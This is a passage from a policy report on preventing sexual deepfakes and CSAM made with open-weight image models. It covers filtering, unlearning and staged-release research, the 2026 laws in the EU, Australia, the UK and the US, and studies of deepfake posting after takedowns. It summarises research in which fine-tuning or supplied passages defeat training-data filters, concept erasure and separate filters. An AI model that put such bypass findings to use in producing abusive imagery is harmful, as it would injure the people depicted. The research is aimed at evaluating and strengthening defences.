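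The best evidence that the effects of filtering can last comes from language models. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, with the same design but different data. For some of the models, they removed documents related to biological threats, using a list of keywords and, in one version, a small classifier that rechecked flagged documents. The strictest filter removed 8–9% of all documents. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge.

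The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using fairly harmless scientific texts in place of dangerous ones. The models resisted this for 10,000 training steps, each a small update to the weights, on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Safeguards added after training had failed after less than a tenth as much training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the best of those later safeguards.

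However, a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats if someone gave it a passage containing the answer. Adding a second safeguard helped, but no combination of safeguards worked against an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied a helpful passage. The models were also small, and the tests measured only factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of further training is not very much, since their attacks took about 17 hours on two processors. They think getting good data would be harder for an attacker. The collection they used, together with its test questions, had cost over $200,000 to make.

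Filtering works only for some things, even in text. Casper and colleagues report that its effects seem to last when developers remove a whole field of science, but not when they remove examples of a simple tendency such as rudeness. They also cite a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge that a model can get from only a few documents.

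### Filtering the training data of image models

There is good reason to expect filtering to hold up less well in image models. The appearance of a naked body is not precise knowledge of that kind, and people can get pictures of one without paying experts $200,000.

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested the other half of Mostaque's choice, removing children from the training data. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a child wearing glasses as a stand-in for an abusive image. They compared more than 20 automated ways of finding children in training data, and the best found 94% of the children. In a dataset with 50 million pictures of children, that method would miss three million.

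They then trained image models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and asked people to judge the results. Their measure of difficulty was the number of attempts someone would need for a 95% chance of success. If each attempt works with probability r, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r at 23%, for example, 12 attempts are enough. The two filtered models needed 12 and 9 attempts with ordinary requests, which would be a small obstacle for anyone who can make an image in seconds. The children in their pictures looked more than seven years older than those from unfiltered models. But after the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on pictures of children, most of the age difference disappeared, and one model needed only one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart while the other needed no more.

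A perfect filter would not have solved the problem. To simulate one, the researchers chose a cartoon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 came out, so the model could not have been trained on it. No prompt produced the character before fine-tuning. Afterwards, 87 out of 100 images showed it wearing glasses. Filtering also had a drawback for lawful users, because one of the models trained without images of children became worse at drawing playgrounds.

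Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering children out of training data offers "no protection to open-weight models". This is true against someone willing to fine-tune, but many people who misuse models only download what others have made. A filtered base model won't give them what they want until somebody publishes a fine-tuned version that does, which thousands of people can then use without training anything. How much a filter prevents will therefore depend partly on how quickly hosting platforms remove such versions.

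### Removing an ability after training

Retraining a large model is expensive, so a developer may prefer to change the finished model's weights to make requests for unwanted content produce something else. Researchers call this unlearning or, for image models, concept erasure.

In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to erased concepts when someone later fine-tunes an image model for an innocent purpose. In one set of tests, they erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then taught the model to draw a particular dog, without showing it any guns. With one established erasure method, ordinary requests for a gun succeeded 2% of the time before the dog training and 24% after it. Requests designed to get round the erasure succeeded 20% of the time before and 51% after.

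Li and colleagues think this happens because fine-tuning barely changes some parts of a model, and these parts tend to drift back towards their original behaviour if the erasure has altered them. Their method makes the erasure only in the other parts. With it, the two success rates after the same dog training were 6% and 16%. The method makes a hobbyist less likely to undo a safeguard by accident, but they acknowledge that no current method of this kind can guarantee that an erased ability stays erased if someone deliberately trains the model on it.

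Kamachee and colleagues mention another method for image models that withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on explicit images. Such figures need independent checks. Casper and colleagues found that inventors of safeguards for language models often report that their methods withstand training on thousands of examples, but outside testers undo even the best safeguards within several hundred training steps.

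### Filters supplied with the weights

Many developers publish a separate filter that checks requests or finished images. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the filter out, as users of the first Stable Diffusion could. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still recommends such filters because they prevent accidents, stop some unskilled users and save application developers from building their own.

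A licence can make safeguards a little more effective. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the model card for one of the company's newer image models, requires anyone who uses the weights to run a filter or review the images by hand. The company may also check at random whether known operators do so. That could work for an identifiable business, but not for someone who has the model at home and has told nobody.

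### Testing the next model as an abuser would

To find out what people could turn a model into, the developer has to fine-tune it before publication, because testing it as released shows only what they can do without modifying it. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with harmful fine-tuning before release.

For an image model, the developer should fine-tune some copies on harmless material, such as pictures of one person's dog, and check whether the safeguards survive. It should train other copies to recover the missing ability and record how much training that takes. For CSAM, it should use a lawful stand-in for this second test, as Creţu and colleagues did, or leave the test to a body with legal authority. The developer should then run the same tests on its previous model. If the new model is as easy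 to retrain and makes more realistic pictures, it would be more useful to abusers than the old one, even if the released version refuses every explicit request.

Creţu and colleagues suggest that adapting an open-weight model for abuse should take about as much effort as training one from scratch. None of the image safeguards described here comes close to that target. A developer can still decide in advance what test result would delay a release, and publish the figures so that platforms and other developers know what to expect.

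### Releasing in stages

A developer can also open up access gradually. Kamachee and colleagues describe a sequence in which the developer first hosts the model, then offers hosted fine-tuning, then releases some of the model's layers, and finally publishes all the weights. Each stage can reveal a different kind of misuse while there is still time to add safeguards or stop.

The second stage is awkward for image models. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may want to leave training data unrestricted during this stage so that it can see realistic misuse. A company that did this with an image model could end up training sexual models of somebody's classmates on its own computers. It should block such attempts and count them. The third stage has practical problems. Outsiders may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and image generation would be slow if the user's computer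 had to contact the developer's at every step.

A trial period can catch ordinary mistakes before a developer publishes a model's weights. If Stability AI had offered Stable Diffusion 2.0 only through its own website for a month, it would have heard the complaints about how the model drew people and could have corrected the filter before release. Lawful users might then have had less reason to stay with 1.5. But a trial without incidents doesn't prove that a model is safe, since offenders avoid services where someone might be watching. A trial also costs money that a student or a small laboratory may not have.

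### What developers reported in 2026

Black Forest Labs gave the most detailed account in February. It had filtered the training data for FLUX.2 and fine-tuned the models several times to suppress abusive images. It then hired an outside firm, Cinder, to attack five of the models before release with nearly 4,000 prompts, some of which asked the model to undress a person in an uploaded picture or make them look younger. Black Forest Labs reported that its models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba and Tencent. The additional training had reduced failures by 77–98% from earlier versions of the same models.

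Black Forest Labs seems to have learned from its first release. It joined the Internet Watch Foundation in March 2025, seven months after the original Flux came out (Internet Watch Foundation, *IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat harmful AI-generated content*, 2025). But the tests did not cover fine-tuning or adapters, the main way people had used the original to copy real people's likenesses. The company acknowledges that it "could not directly measure" resistance to either. It expects its safeguards to make both harder, which is plausible, but the experiments by Creţu and Li give reason to doubt that the safeguards would hold for long. It also published two of the smallest models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which does not require anyone to use a filter with them.

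LTX, the developer of LTX-Video, took a less gradual approach with its new video model. DataNorth's *LTX releases LTX-2.5* reports that LTX released the weights and the paid interface on the same day, 11 August 2026. The release included a raw version of the model intended for fine-tuning, and LTX supplies the tools to do it. The raw version is useful to a film studio that wants its own visual style, but it would normally lack any safeguards that a developer adds late in training. An abuser who started from it would only have to undo the effects of data filtering.

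### What a successor can prevent

A safer successor can keep abusers from using the improvements, at least for a while. If the new model makes far more convincing video than the old one but cannot depict sex, someone who wants abusive video has to use the old model, retrain the new one or wait for somebody else to retrain it. Developers who build applications on the new model will also start from something less dangerous. Kamachee and colleagues add that large developers' early choices influence what later developers build and what users expect, so careful releases are worthwhile even when a careless rival already exists.

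Releasing a safer model does not remove existing copies of the first one. Existing adapters still work with those copies, but usually not with a new model that has a different structure. The old model may also be easier to run. FLUX.2 [dev] has 32 billion weights and needs compressing to fit on even a top-end home graphics card, whereas the first Stable Diffusion ran on much cheaper ones. A new release also does not help anyone whose image has already been abused.

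However, a good successor can make it easier on lawful users when the developer withdraws the old model. They lose little if the replacement draws people at least as well, runs on the same computers and comes with help for moving their work across. The UK AI Security Institute recommends both withdrawing a harmful model and releasing a safer one, since stopping downloads slows the old model's spread and a replacement can make it obsolete sooner. Stability AI would have struggled to do this in 2022, because Stable Diffusion 2.0 was worse at portraits and Runway controlled the main page for 1.5. A developer that controls its own pages should stop offering the old model once the new one can do the same lawful work, because otherwise anyone who dislikes the new safeguards can download the old version.

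## What does the law require at the end of 2026?

The European Union, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all passed laws against sexual deepfakes. None plainly states what a company must do when somebody builds an abusive derivative from weights it has already published. The laws mostly bind the person who makes or shares the images, the site that carries them, and the business that offers a finished tool. The EU's new ban comes closest to binding the company that published the weights, but its scope is not yet clear.

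### The EU's ban on AI systems that make NCII or CSAM

The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers realistic intimate or sexual images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly agreed to them. It also covers CSAM, including wholly synthetic material. The European Parliament voted for the ban on 16 June, according to Clubic's *Loi sur l'IA* (2026), and the final text followed on 8 July. That text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

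A company breaks the ban if it places an AI system on the EU market, or puts one into service, in either of these cases:

- The company intends the system to make such material.
- The system's design or training makes such material a foreseeable and repeatable result without significant technical modification, and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

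The second case can cover a general image generator even if its maker never wanted it used to make NCII. *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, by the law firm Paul Weiss, also advises that the ban covers more than purpose-built nudifiers. Users violate the ban only if they set out to make the prohibited material. A company may still offer a system for making sexual images of consenting people, but the system must include a reliable way to collect and prove their consent.

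### Are bare weights an "AI system"?

The ban mentions only AI systems, and the AI Act distinguishes systems from models. According to one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that come before the articles, a model needs further components to become a system, such as a user interface, which a file of weights lacks. The amendment's drafters could have included models in the ban, as they did in another article of the same regulation, which lets companies process sensitive data to correct bias in "AI systems and models".

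Two passages in recital 12, however, suggest that the ban may cover weights alone. In the first, the European Union lists data cleaning and refusal training among the possible safeguards, and developers do both while making the model. The European Union also tells authorities to consider a system's "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)" when they judge which corrections are reasonable, which suggests that the ban covers at least some open releases. But a company can openly release a complete program, including its interface, so this second passage doesn't prove that the ban covers weights alone.

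*EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026), written for a Swedish digital-rights group, runs into the same difficulty. It argues that anyone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion or Flux to undress people in images becomes the provider of a banned system and cannot lawfully share the result in the EU, but concedes that the ban may not cover the distribution of weights as such.

The most natural reading is that the ban covers a package anyone can run immediately but not a file of weights alone. Many releases fall between the two. If a developer posts weights with the code to run them and a page where visitors can try the model, a regulator could fairly call that a system, because it gives users most of what they need. An adapter fits the definition poorly, even if its purpose is obvious, because it does nothing without its base model.

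The AI Act exempts many openly licensed systems from its other rules, but Alexandersson points out that an open-source release that counts as a system is still subject to this ban.

Hobbyists may fall outside the AI Act for a different reason. The Act defines placing something on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free. A company that gives away weights to attract customers for its hosted version is probably acting commercially, but someone who posts an adapter for fun probably isn't. The Act also excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so Alexandersson is probably wrong that someone who makes a nude image of a neighbour on a home computer directly breaches the ban. That person is subject to national criminal law, which still varies between member states. A 2024 directive requires member states to criminalise making and publishing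 such images, but they have until June 2027 to comply.

### Which safeguards are good enough?

According to recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned material or make it sufficiently less likely. They must also withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them that don't involve "significant technical modification", which the regulation doesn't define.

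A user can leave out a separate filter with a small change to the code, so a developer that relies on such a filter alone would have trouble defending itself. Training a new adapter on hundreds of pictures looks much more like a significant modification. Downloading an adapter that somebody else has trained is harder to classify, because it takes the user almost no effort but changes the model a good deal. Whether the ban applies depends on what the system's own design, training and capabilities make foreseeable. That favours a developer whose model is well filtered when released, even if other people later publish adapters that undo the filtering.

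No published safeguard for open image models reliably withstands deliberate fine-tuning, so the state of the art is modest. A developer could therefore meet the standard with safeguards that a determined person can break, but it would need evidence that they work against everyone else. Black Forest Labs could cite the outside tests of FLUX.2. A developer whose technical report never mentions sexual content would need evidence from another source.

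The duty to correct reported misuse matters most to a developer after release. The European Union expects more from companies that keep control of a system, for instance by offering it through a website, where they can track and report misuse. For a developer that has released its weights, a reasonable correction would presumably involve what it still offers, such as the download page and the hosted version.

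A company that released its model in 2022 could also argue that it has done nothing new since the ban began, because placing a system on the market means supplying it for the first time. An authority might reply that a duty to correct reported misuse would have little effect if it ended on the day of release. The AI Act gives some older systems extra time to comply with other rules, but it expressly excludes this ban from that extension.

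### Fines and enforcement in the EU

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized firms (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €70 million, and a start-up with €2 million in turnover up to €140,000.

National authorities enforce most of the ban. The EU's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include many developers' hosted image generators. It can impose daily penalties on a company that ignores its orders. Anyone can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is accepting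 comments until 8 January 2027, so companies had to comply before the guidance was final.

### Other EU rules for open models and their hosts

The AI Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, and these do cover bare weights. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and to companies building on their models. It must still publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. It loses the exemption if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, or if the licence forbids commercial use. None of these duties requires the developer of an ordinary image model to look for abusive derivatives.

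People who make derivatives rarely take on these duties. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training an adapter uses a tiny fraction of that.

The law that mainly applies to hosting platforms is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries. A platform isn't liable for illegal content that a user uploads unless it knows about the content and fails to act "expeditiously". The definition of illegal content is broad enough to include a model file if distributing the file breaks EU or national law. A notice gives the platform that knowledge if it contains the content's exact address and enough explanation for a careful reader to see why the content is illegal. A releaser that links to the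 adapter and explains whom it depicts therefore achieves much more, legally, than one that writes "please look into this user".

"Expeditiously" sets no deadline in hours, unlike the 48-hour limits in the United States and Britain. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast in *Targeted and Ignored*. They also object that the DSA's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms, while most of the harm is on small sites, often offshore. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and connected 50 of them, 46 of whom were women, with sexual deepfakes. They found live manipulated images of only eight. Many of the others appeared on pages that advertised nudifier tools next to their names, or only in leftover search results. Shultz and colleagues want the EU's rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models too, which suggests they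 don't think the ban clearly does.

*Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported on 30 July that the European Commission was examining the AI Forensics audit of Hugging Face and had pointed to both the DSA and the AI Act. Examining an audit is well short of opening formal proceedings. When the ban took effect in December, the Commission sent questions about nudifier apps under the DSA to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It did not name Hugging Face as a recipient. Starting with app stores made sense because they are the main way people find these apps, but the models inside the apps often come from elsewhere.

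### Australia: rules for sites that host models

Australia has gone furthest in explicitly regulating model hosts. A 2024 industry standard from its online safety regulator, eSafety, covers platforms that distribute AI models as well as services that can generate seriously harmful material. The standard, which has applied since December 2024, deals with CSAM, pro-terror material and similar content, so sexual images of adults generally fall outside it.

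eSafety warned Hugging Face that Australians were downloading models from platforms like it and using them to make CSAM, including depictions of real children and of survivors of abuse. In November 2025 eSafety announced that the company had changed its terms of service. All account holders must now take steps to minimise the risk that people will use the models they upload to make CSAM or pro-terror material. If Hugging Face learns that someone has broken these terms, from a user's report or from its own checks, it has to enforce them. If it doesn't, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

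Hugging Face's terms apply to every account holder, including those outside Australia, so a Chinese or German company that publishes its base model there has accepted a duty that its own government may not have imposed. The duty is contractual, and Hugging Face enforces it. "Steps to minimise the risks" could mean anything from filtering the training data to adding a line to the model card. eSafety can penalise Hugging Face for tolerating breaches, which gives Hugging Face a reason to ask developers for more than a line in the model card.

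eSafety has also taken on an application operator. In September 2025 it formally warned a British company whose three nudifier services received about 100,000 visits a month from Australia and advertised options for "schoolgirl" images. The company withdrew the services from the country. That is quick for a regulator, although a block on Australian visitors does nothing for children elsewhere, and some Australians will get round it.

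For images of adults, eSafety relies on its older power to order a site to remove an intimate image, normally within 24 hours. That power doesn't cover the model that made the image. Users can also be prosecuted. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, reports that sending a sexual deepfake of an adult carries up to six years in prison under Australian federal law, or seven if the sender also made or altered it.

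### The United Kingdom: offences for tools

*Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026) makes it an offence in England and Wales to adapt, supply or even possess "child sexual abuse image-generators", punishable by up to five years in prison. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* states that the offence will also apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland. In late July 2026 the section was still marked "prospective", meaning it had not yet come into force.

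Because possession is an offence, a developer that downloaded a suspicious adapter to check whether it made CSAM could be breaking the law. The act therefore lets ministers authorise suitable organisations to hold these generators for purposes such as testing. The communications regulator Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have their own defences. The EU's ban also allows testing, but only where national law already provides a defence.

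The same act amends the Sexual Offences Act 2003 to address tools for generating fake intimate images of adults. Under the section headed *Purported intimate image generators*, it is an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator" of such images. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes the offence more broadly, as covering any tool that "can generate" them or help to. The difference matters a lot to developers who release image models, because nearly every capable model can generate a fake nude, at least after fine-tuning, but few companies supply one for that use.

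The statute's wording carries more weight than a factsheet, and it suggests that the offence depends on a tool's purpose. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) supports this reading by presenting the clause as a ban on nudification tools. A company that publishes a general model for illustrators would probably not be committing an offence, but someone who trains and shares an adapter for undressing a named woman probably would. Prosecutors have not yet shown how they will treat cases in between, such as a general model for adult content whose maker knows that most people use it on photographs of real women. The Home Office gave police guidance on the new offences only in mid-October, in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

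Users in England and Wales already commit an offence if they intentionally create an intimate image of somebody without consent, or ask someone else to create one. Bailie notes that only magistrates' courts can try these cases, which keeps the sentences low.

Platforms have a new duty to take down non-consensual intimate images as soon as they reasonably can, and within 48 hours of a report. When ministers announced the duty in February 2026, they said companies that failed to comply could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. The duty covers only images, so a platform could comply fully and still host the adapter.

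### The United States: removing images, not models

The main federal law is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, enacted in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish NCII, including realistic AI-generated images, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if a child. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly carry their users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty and can seek civil penalties.

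The Act barely applies to models. A model is not an image, so nobody can use the 48-hour procedure to have one removed. Training an adapter on someone's photographs is not a crime under the Act, and neither is making fake nudes of that person and keeping them private. A company that publishes weights on its own website, with no forum for users, has no removal duty. If an adapter's page on a hosting platform includes two sample pictures of the victim, she can demand that the platform delete the pictures, but the platform can keep hosting the adapter. Civitai cited new American law among its reasons for banning models of real people, but the Act did not require that ban.

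A victim could sue instead. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and would probably protect a host sued over a user's adapter. The company that released the base model would find it harder to use this defense, because the model is its own work. But the victim would still have to persuade a court that the release was negligent or the model was a defective product, and that the company should be liable for what a stranger did with it.

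The best-known lawsuits don't test whether a company is liable when it has only published a model's weights. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudifier sites, who ran finished services and advertised what those services did. In January 2026 the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over sexualised images that Grok had made of her. xAI could have refused the requests, whereas a company that had only published weights would argue that it never received any.

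### One letter in four jurisdictions

Suppose the man who posted an adapter of his former colleague on a hosting platform also included two sample pictures of her, and her lawyer sends a link to the company that released the base model. The legal requirements then depend a good deal on where everyone involved is. The table assumes that they are all in the same place and that the new British offences are in force.

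| | The company | The man | The platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Must correct the misuse if its release counts as an AI system | Answers to national criminal law; probably outside the AI Act's ban unless he acts commercially | Must act quickly once it has a well-explained notice of illegal content |
| Australia | No clear duty, because the victim is an adult | Up to seven years in prison for making the pictures and sharing them | Must remove the pictures if eSafety orders it to |
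| United Kingdom | No clear duty, because it didn't supply the model for this use | Commits offences by creating the pictures and by making and supplying the adapter | Must remove the pictures within 48 hours |
| United States | No federal duty to act | Up to two years in prison for publishing the pictures | Must remove the pictures within 48 hours of her request |

The company has more duties if, besides publishing weights, it runs a website where customers can load adapters and generate images. In the EU that website is an AI system on any reading of the law, so the company needs safeguards against NCII and has to respond when the letter shows that they failed. If the company also stores customers' adapters and displays them in a public gallery, it is a host and has a host's duties in all four places.

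The legal requirements would also change if the person in the photographs were 15. In Australia, Hugging Face would have to enforce its terms against the man or risk a penalty. In Britain, the company's staff could commit an offence by downloading the adapter, so they should report only its address. In the United States, a platform that becomes aware of apparent child sexual abuse material has to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

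Ignoring the lawyer's letter is risky even where no statute requires a reply. The EU's ban expressly refers to reported misuse, and an American court deciding a negligence claim would consider what the company knew and when. If someone uses the same adapter to harm a second woman six months later, her lawyer will ask for the first letter and any reply the company sent.

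## Do takedowns reduce abuse?

Takedown laws are based on the assumption that removing abusive material reduces abuse. That is hard to check, and the best evidence on whether removing a model reduces abuse is indirect. The most careful related study, a count of sexual deepfakes on forums, found that posting rose after the US House of Representatives passed a new law and a major deepfake site closed. However, research on film and music piracy suggests that people do less of something when it becomes harder. Both findings could be right if the people who keep posting on forums are the least likely to give up.

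### A law and a closure in spring 2025

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which was then almost certain to become law because the president had indicated that he would sign it. A week later MrDeepFakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down. Its operators said that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn. Nobody has confirmed that the provider withdrew because of the law.

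Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined what happened next on three other sites. They treated the vote and the closure as a single event because they came so close together. They named only one of the sites, to avoid sending visitors to the others:

- Site A is a large forum with a section for AI fakes, which allows only adults who are famous enough to meet its rules.
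- Site B is an image site where users label their posts with tags such as "AI-generated".
- 4chan is an anonymous message board. The study covered a section where people ask others to find or make sexual images.

The researchers read the text of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section and judged that 86.1% asked for fake sexual images of real people. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

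They counted weekly posts on each site from November 2024 to September 2025. On sites A and B, they also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who had not posted in the previous two months.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Comparing posts before and after the events would be misleading if a site was already growing. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore used synthetic control, a method that estimates how many posts there would have been without the events.

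Suppose that, before the events, the number of posts in a site's deepfake section closely followed a mix of two ordinary pornography sections, with weights of 60% and 40%. If those sections have 1,000 and 500 posts in a later week, the expected number of deepfake posts is

0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 500 = 800

If people actually post 1,100 deepfakes that week, the gap is 300. Software chooses the weights, which can't be negative and must add up to 1, so that the mix of ordinary sections matches the deepfake section as closely as possible before the events. The method assumes that the events didn't affect the ordinary sections and that, without the events, the mix would have kept matching the deepfake section.

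The researchers ran placebo tests to judge whether a gap was unusually large. They repeated the analysis for each ordinary section as if the events had affected it. For every section, they then divided the average squared gap after the events by the average squared gap before them. The ratio is high if a section's mix fitted well before the events and badly afterwards. If the deepfake section has the highest ratio of the 27 sections, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037, which is roughly the chance that it would rank first by luck.

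Only nine other 4chan sections were suitable for comparison, making ten in total. The lowest possible p-value was therefore 1/10, so even a very large effect couldn't have met the usual threshold of 0.05. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro count the 4chan result as significant because its p-value was the lowest possible, but it is weaker evidence than the results from the other two sites.

### More posts on all three sites

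| Site and section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank of ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, AI fakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site A, AI fakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
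| Site B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

The gap on site A is large relative to its section's average of about 1,500 posts a week over the whole study. The 4chan section had about 10,000 a week and the "AI-generated" tag on site B about 900. The results for "Fakes" and "Celebrities" could easily be chance. Users of site B may also have started avoiding those two tags without posting any fewer fakes.

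Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly led people to move their activity elsewhere instead of stopping. But people moving from MrDeepFakes can't easily explain the whole increase. Earlier research had counted only 1,880 contributors on that site, while site A alone gained about 2,560 more newly active contributors than expected (an extra 111 a week for 23 weeks). Something else probably drew people in as well, although some of the new contributors may have only watched videos on MrDeepFakes, and anyone who stopped for two months and came back could be counted twice.

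### Other explanations for the increase

Posting on site A began to rise in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. The researchers reran the analysis with a start date of 16 March, Britain's deadline for sites to assess the risk of illegal content under its Online Safety Act. The average gap was then 763 posts a week, slightly more than before. They suggest that users may have changed sites because they expected the American law or in response to the British one, but say they can't tell which.

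Better image generators could also explain the rise, because they would affect deepfakes much more than the ordinary pornography in the comparison sections. If AI images were becoming more popular everywhere that spring, the method would show a gap even if the law and the closure had no effect. The "AI-generated" tag on site B also seems to cover images of people who don't exist, so part of the growth there may not have been abuse. 4chan was also offline from 14 to 25 April, which makes the weeks around the vote hard to interpret.

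The study is therefore good evidence that posting rose, but much weaker evidence that the law or the closure caused the increase. It does make it very unlikely that the two events together caused a large fall in posting on these sites.

The study also barely tests takedowns. The Act's 48-hour removal rule did not apply until May 2026, eight months after the data end. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence of takedowns on any of the three sites during the study. Site A doesn't appear to honour removal requests and offers no way to make one. 4chan accepts them, but its posts disappear within days anyway, often before anyone could act on a request. Site B generally seems to comply with requests. The study shows what happened when one site closed and others carried on much as before, not what might happen if all of them removed abusive images quickly.

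Finally, the researchers counted posts of images and requests for them. They did not measure how easily people could get models, how many people viewed the images or how many people the images depicted.

Still, closures have moved activity to other sites before. MrDeepFakes opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also cite research by Zeng, Danaher and Smith on two large American sex-advertising sites that closed in 2018, around the time Congress passed laws against them. Within months, advertisements and visits had risen significantly on foreign sites beyond the reach of American law, and the closures had no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women.

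### The case for making abuse harder

Kamachee and colleagues argue that a company can prevent some abuse by withdrawing or safeguarding its model, even if another capable model is already available. They reject the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, their name for the conclusion many people draw from cases like these that removal is futile. They accept that a determined person can find a copy, but many of the people who make NCII are teenagers with little technical skill. Some will give up if they have to search for an hour, install unfamiliar software or ask a stranger for help. Obstacles can also keep abuse from seeming normal, and someone who has deliberately got round a safeguard can't easily plead ignorance in court.

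Kamachee and colleagues draw their main evidence from online piracy. Pirated films never disappear from the internet, but they cite a 2023 review by the economist Michael Smith, which found that legal sales rise by 11–14% when search engines remove links to pirated copies. The review, a policy memo for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, summarises two decades of peer-reviewed research on piracy. They also cite research by Brett Danaher and others, which found that people turn to legal sources when search engines merely move pirate sites further down the results.

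This is good evidence that small obstacles can change what people do online, but it doesn't show how much abuse a takedown would prevent. The figure measures the rise in legal sales, which doesn't tell us how much piracy fell. Suppose people buy 100 copies of a film and pirate another 50. If sales rise by 12% and all 12 extra purchases replace pirated copies, piracy falls by 24%. If people had pirated 500 copies, the same 12 purchases would reduce piracy by only 2.4%.

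People who pirate films also have an easy alternative, which is to pay for them. Someone who wants a sexual image of a classmate has no lawful way to get one, so they may search harder. But someone looking for a pirated film risks very little by continuing to look, while someone who asks strangers for help with NCII may fear being caught or feel ashamed. We don't know which of these differences matters more.

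*Piracy and Copyright Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Danaher, Smith and Telang, reviews measures against piracy and concludes that it would be difficult to identify the best policy without more evidence. Danaher and Smith also wrote the research on sex advertising, with a third researcher. They have therefore found that making something harder to reach can work against piracy, but that closing the leading sites can fail in sex advertising, possibly because the foreign advertising sites were almost as easy to use as the ones that had closed. If so, a takedown will work better when the remaining alternatives are harder to find or use.

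### What happened after models were removed

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) comes closest to a before-and-after count of models. It searched eight platforms for image models whose makers advertised them for purposes that at least one major platform prohibits or restricts. Civitai tightened its general content rules on 23 April 2025, a month before it banned models of real people. *Monet* counted 451 new models of this kind on Civitai in April and 446 in May, so the tighter rules made almost no difference to the number. The day after Civitai announced these rules, a large batch of its models appeared on another site.

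These numbers are weak evidence about NCII. The count includes models of cartoon characters that may infringe copyright, and only 935 of the 23,947 models in the whole dataset imitated real people. The researchers were also still collecting data in May 2026, and they would probably have missed a model on Civitai if the site had deleted it before they searched. The count may therefore leave out the models that the new rules affected.

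Wang and colleagues also found 997 models that people could still get elsewhere after Civitai had removed them. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, found the same problem among models that people shared for abuse. In early 2026 they collected links from the 4chan section that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had studied. Nearly all the explicit models were on a single site, and 63% of the models there had disappeared from their original platform at least once. However, people share links that work, and a model that vanished completely when a platform deleted it would appear in neither study. We therefore can't work out what share of removed models survives.

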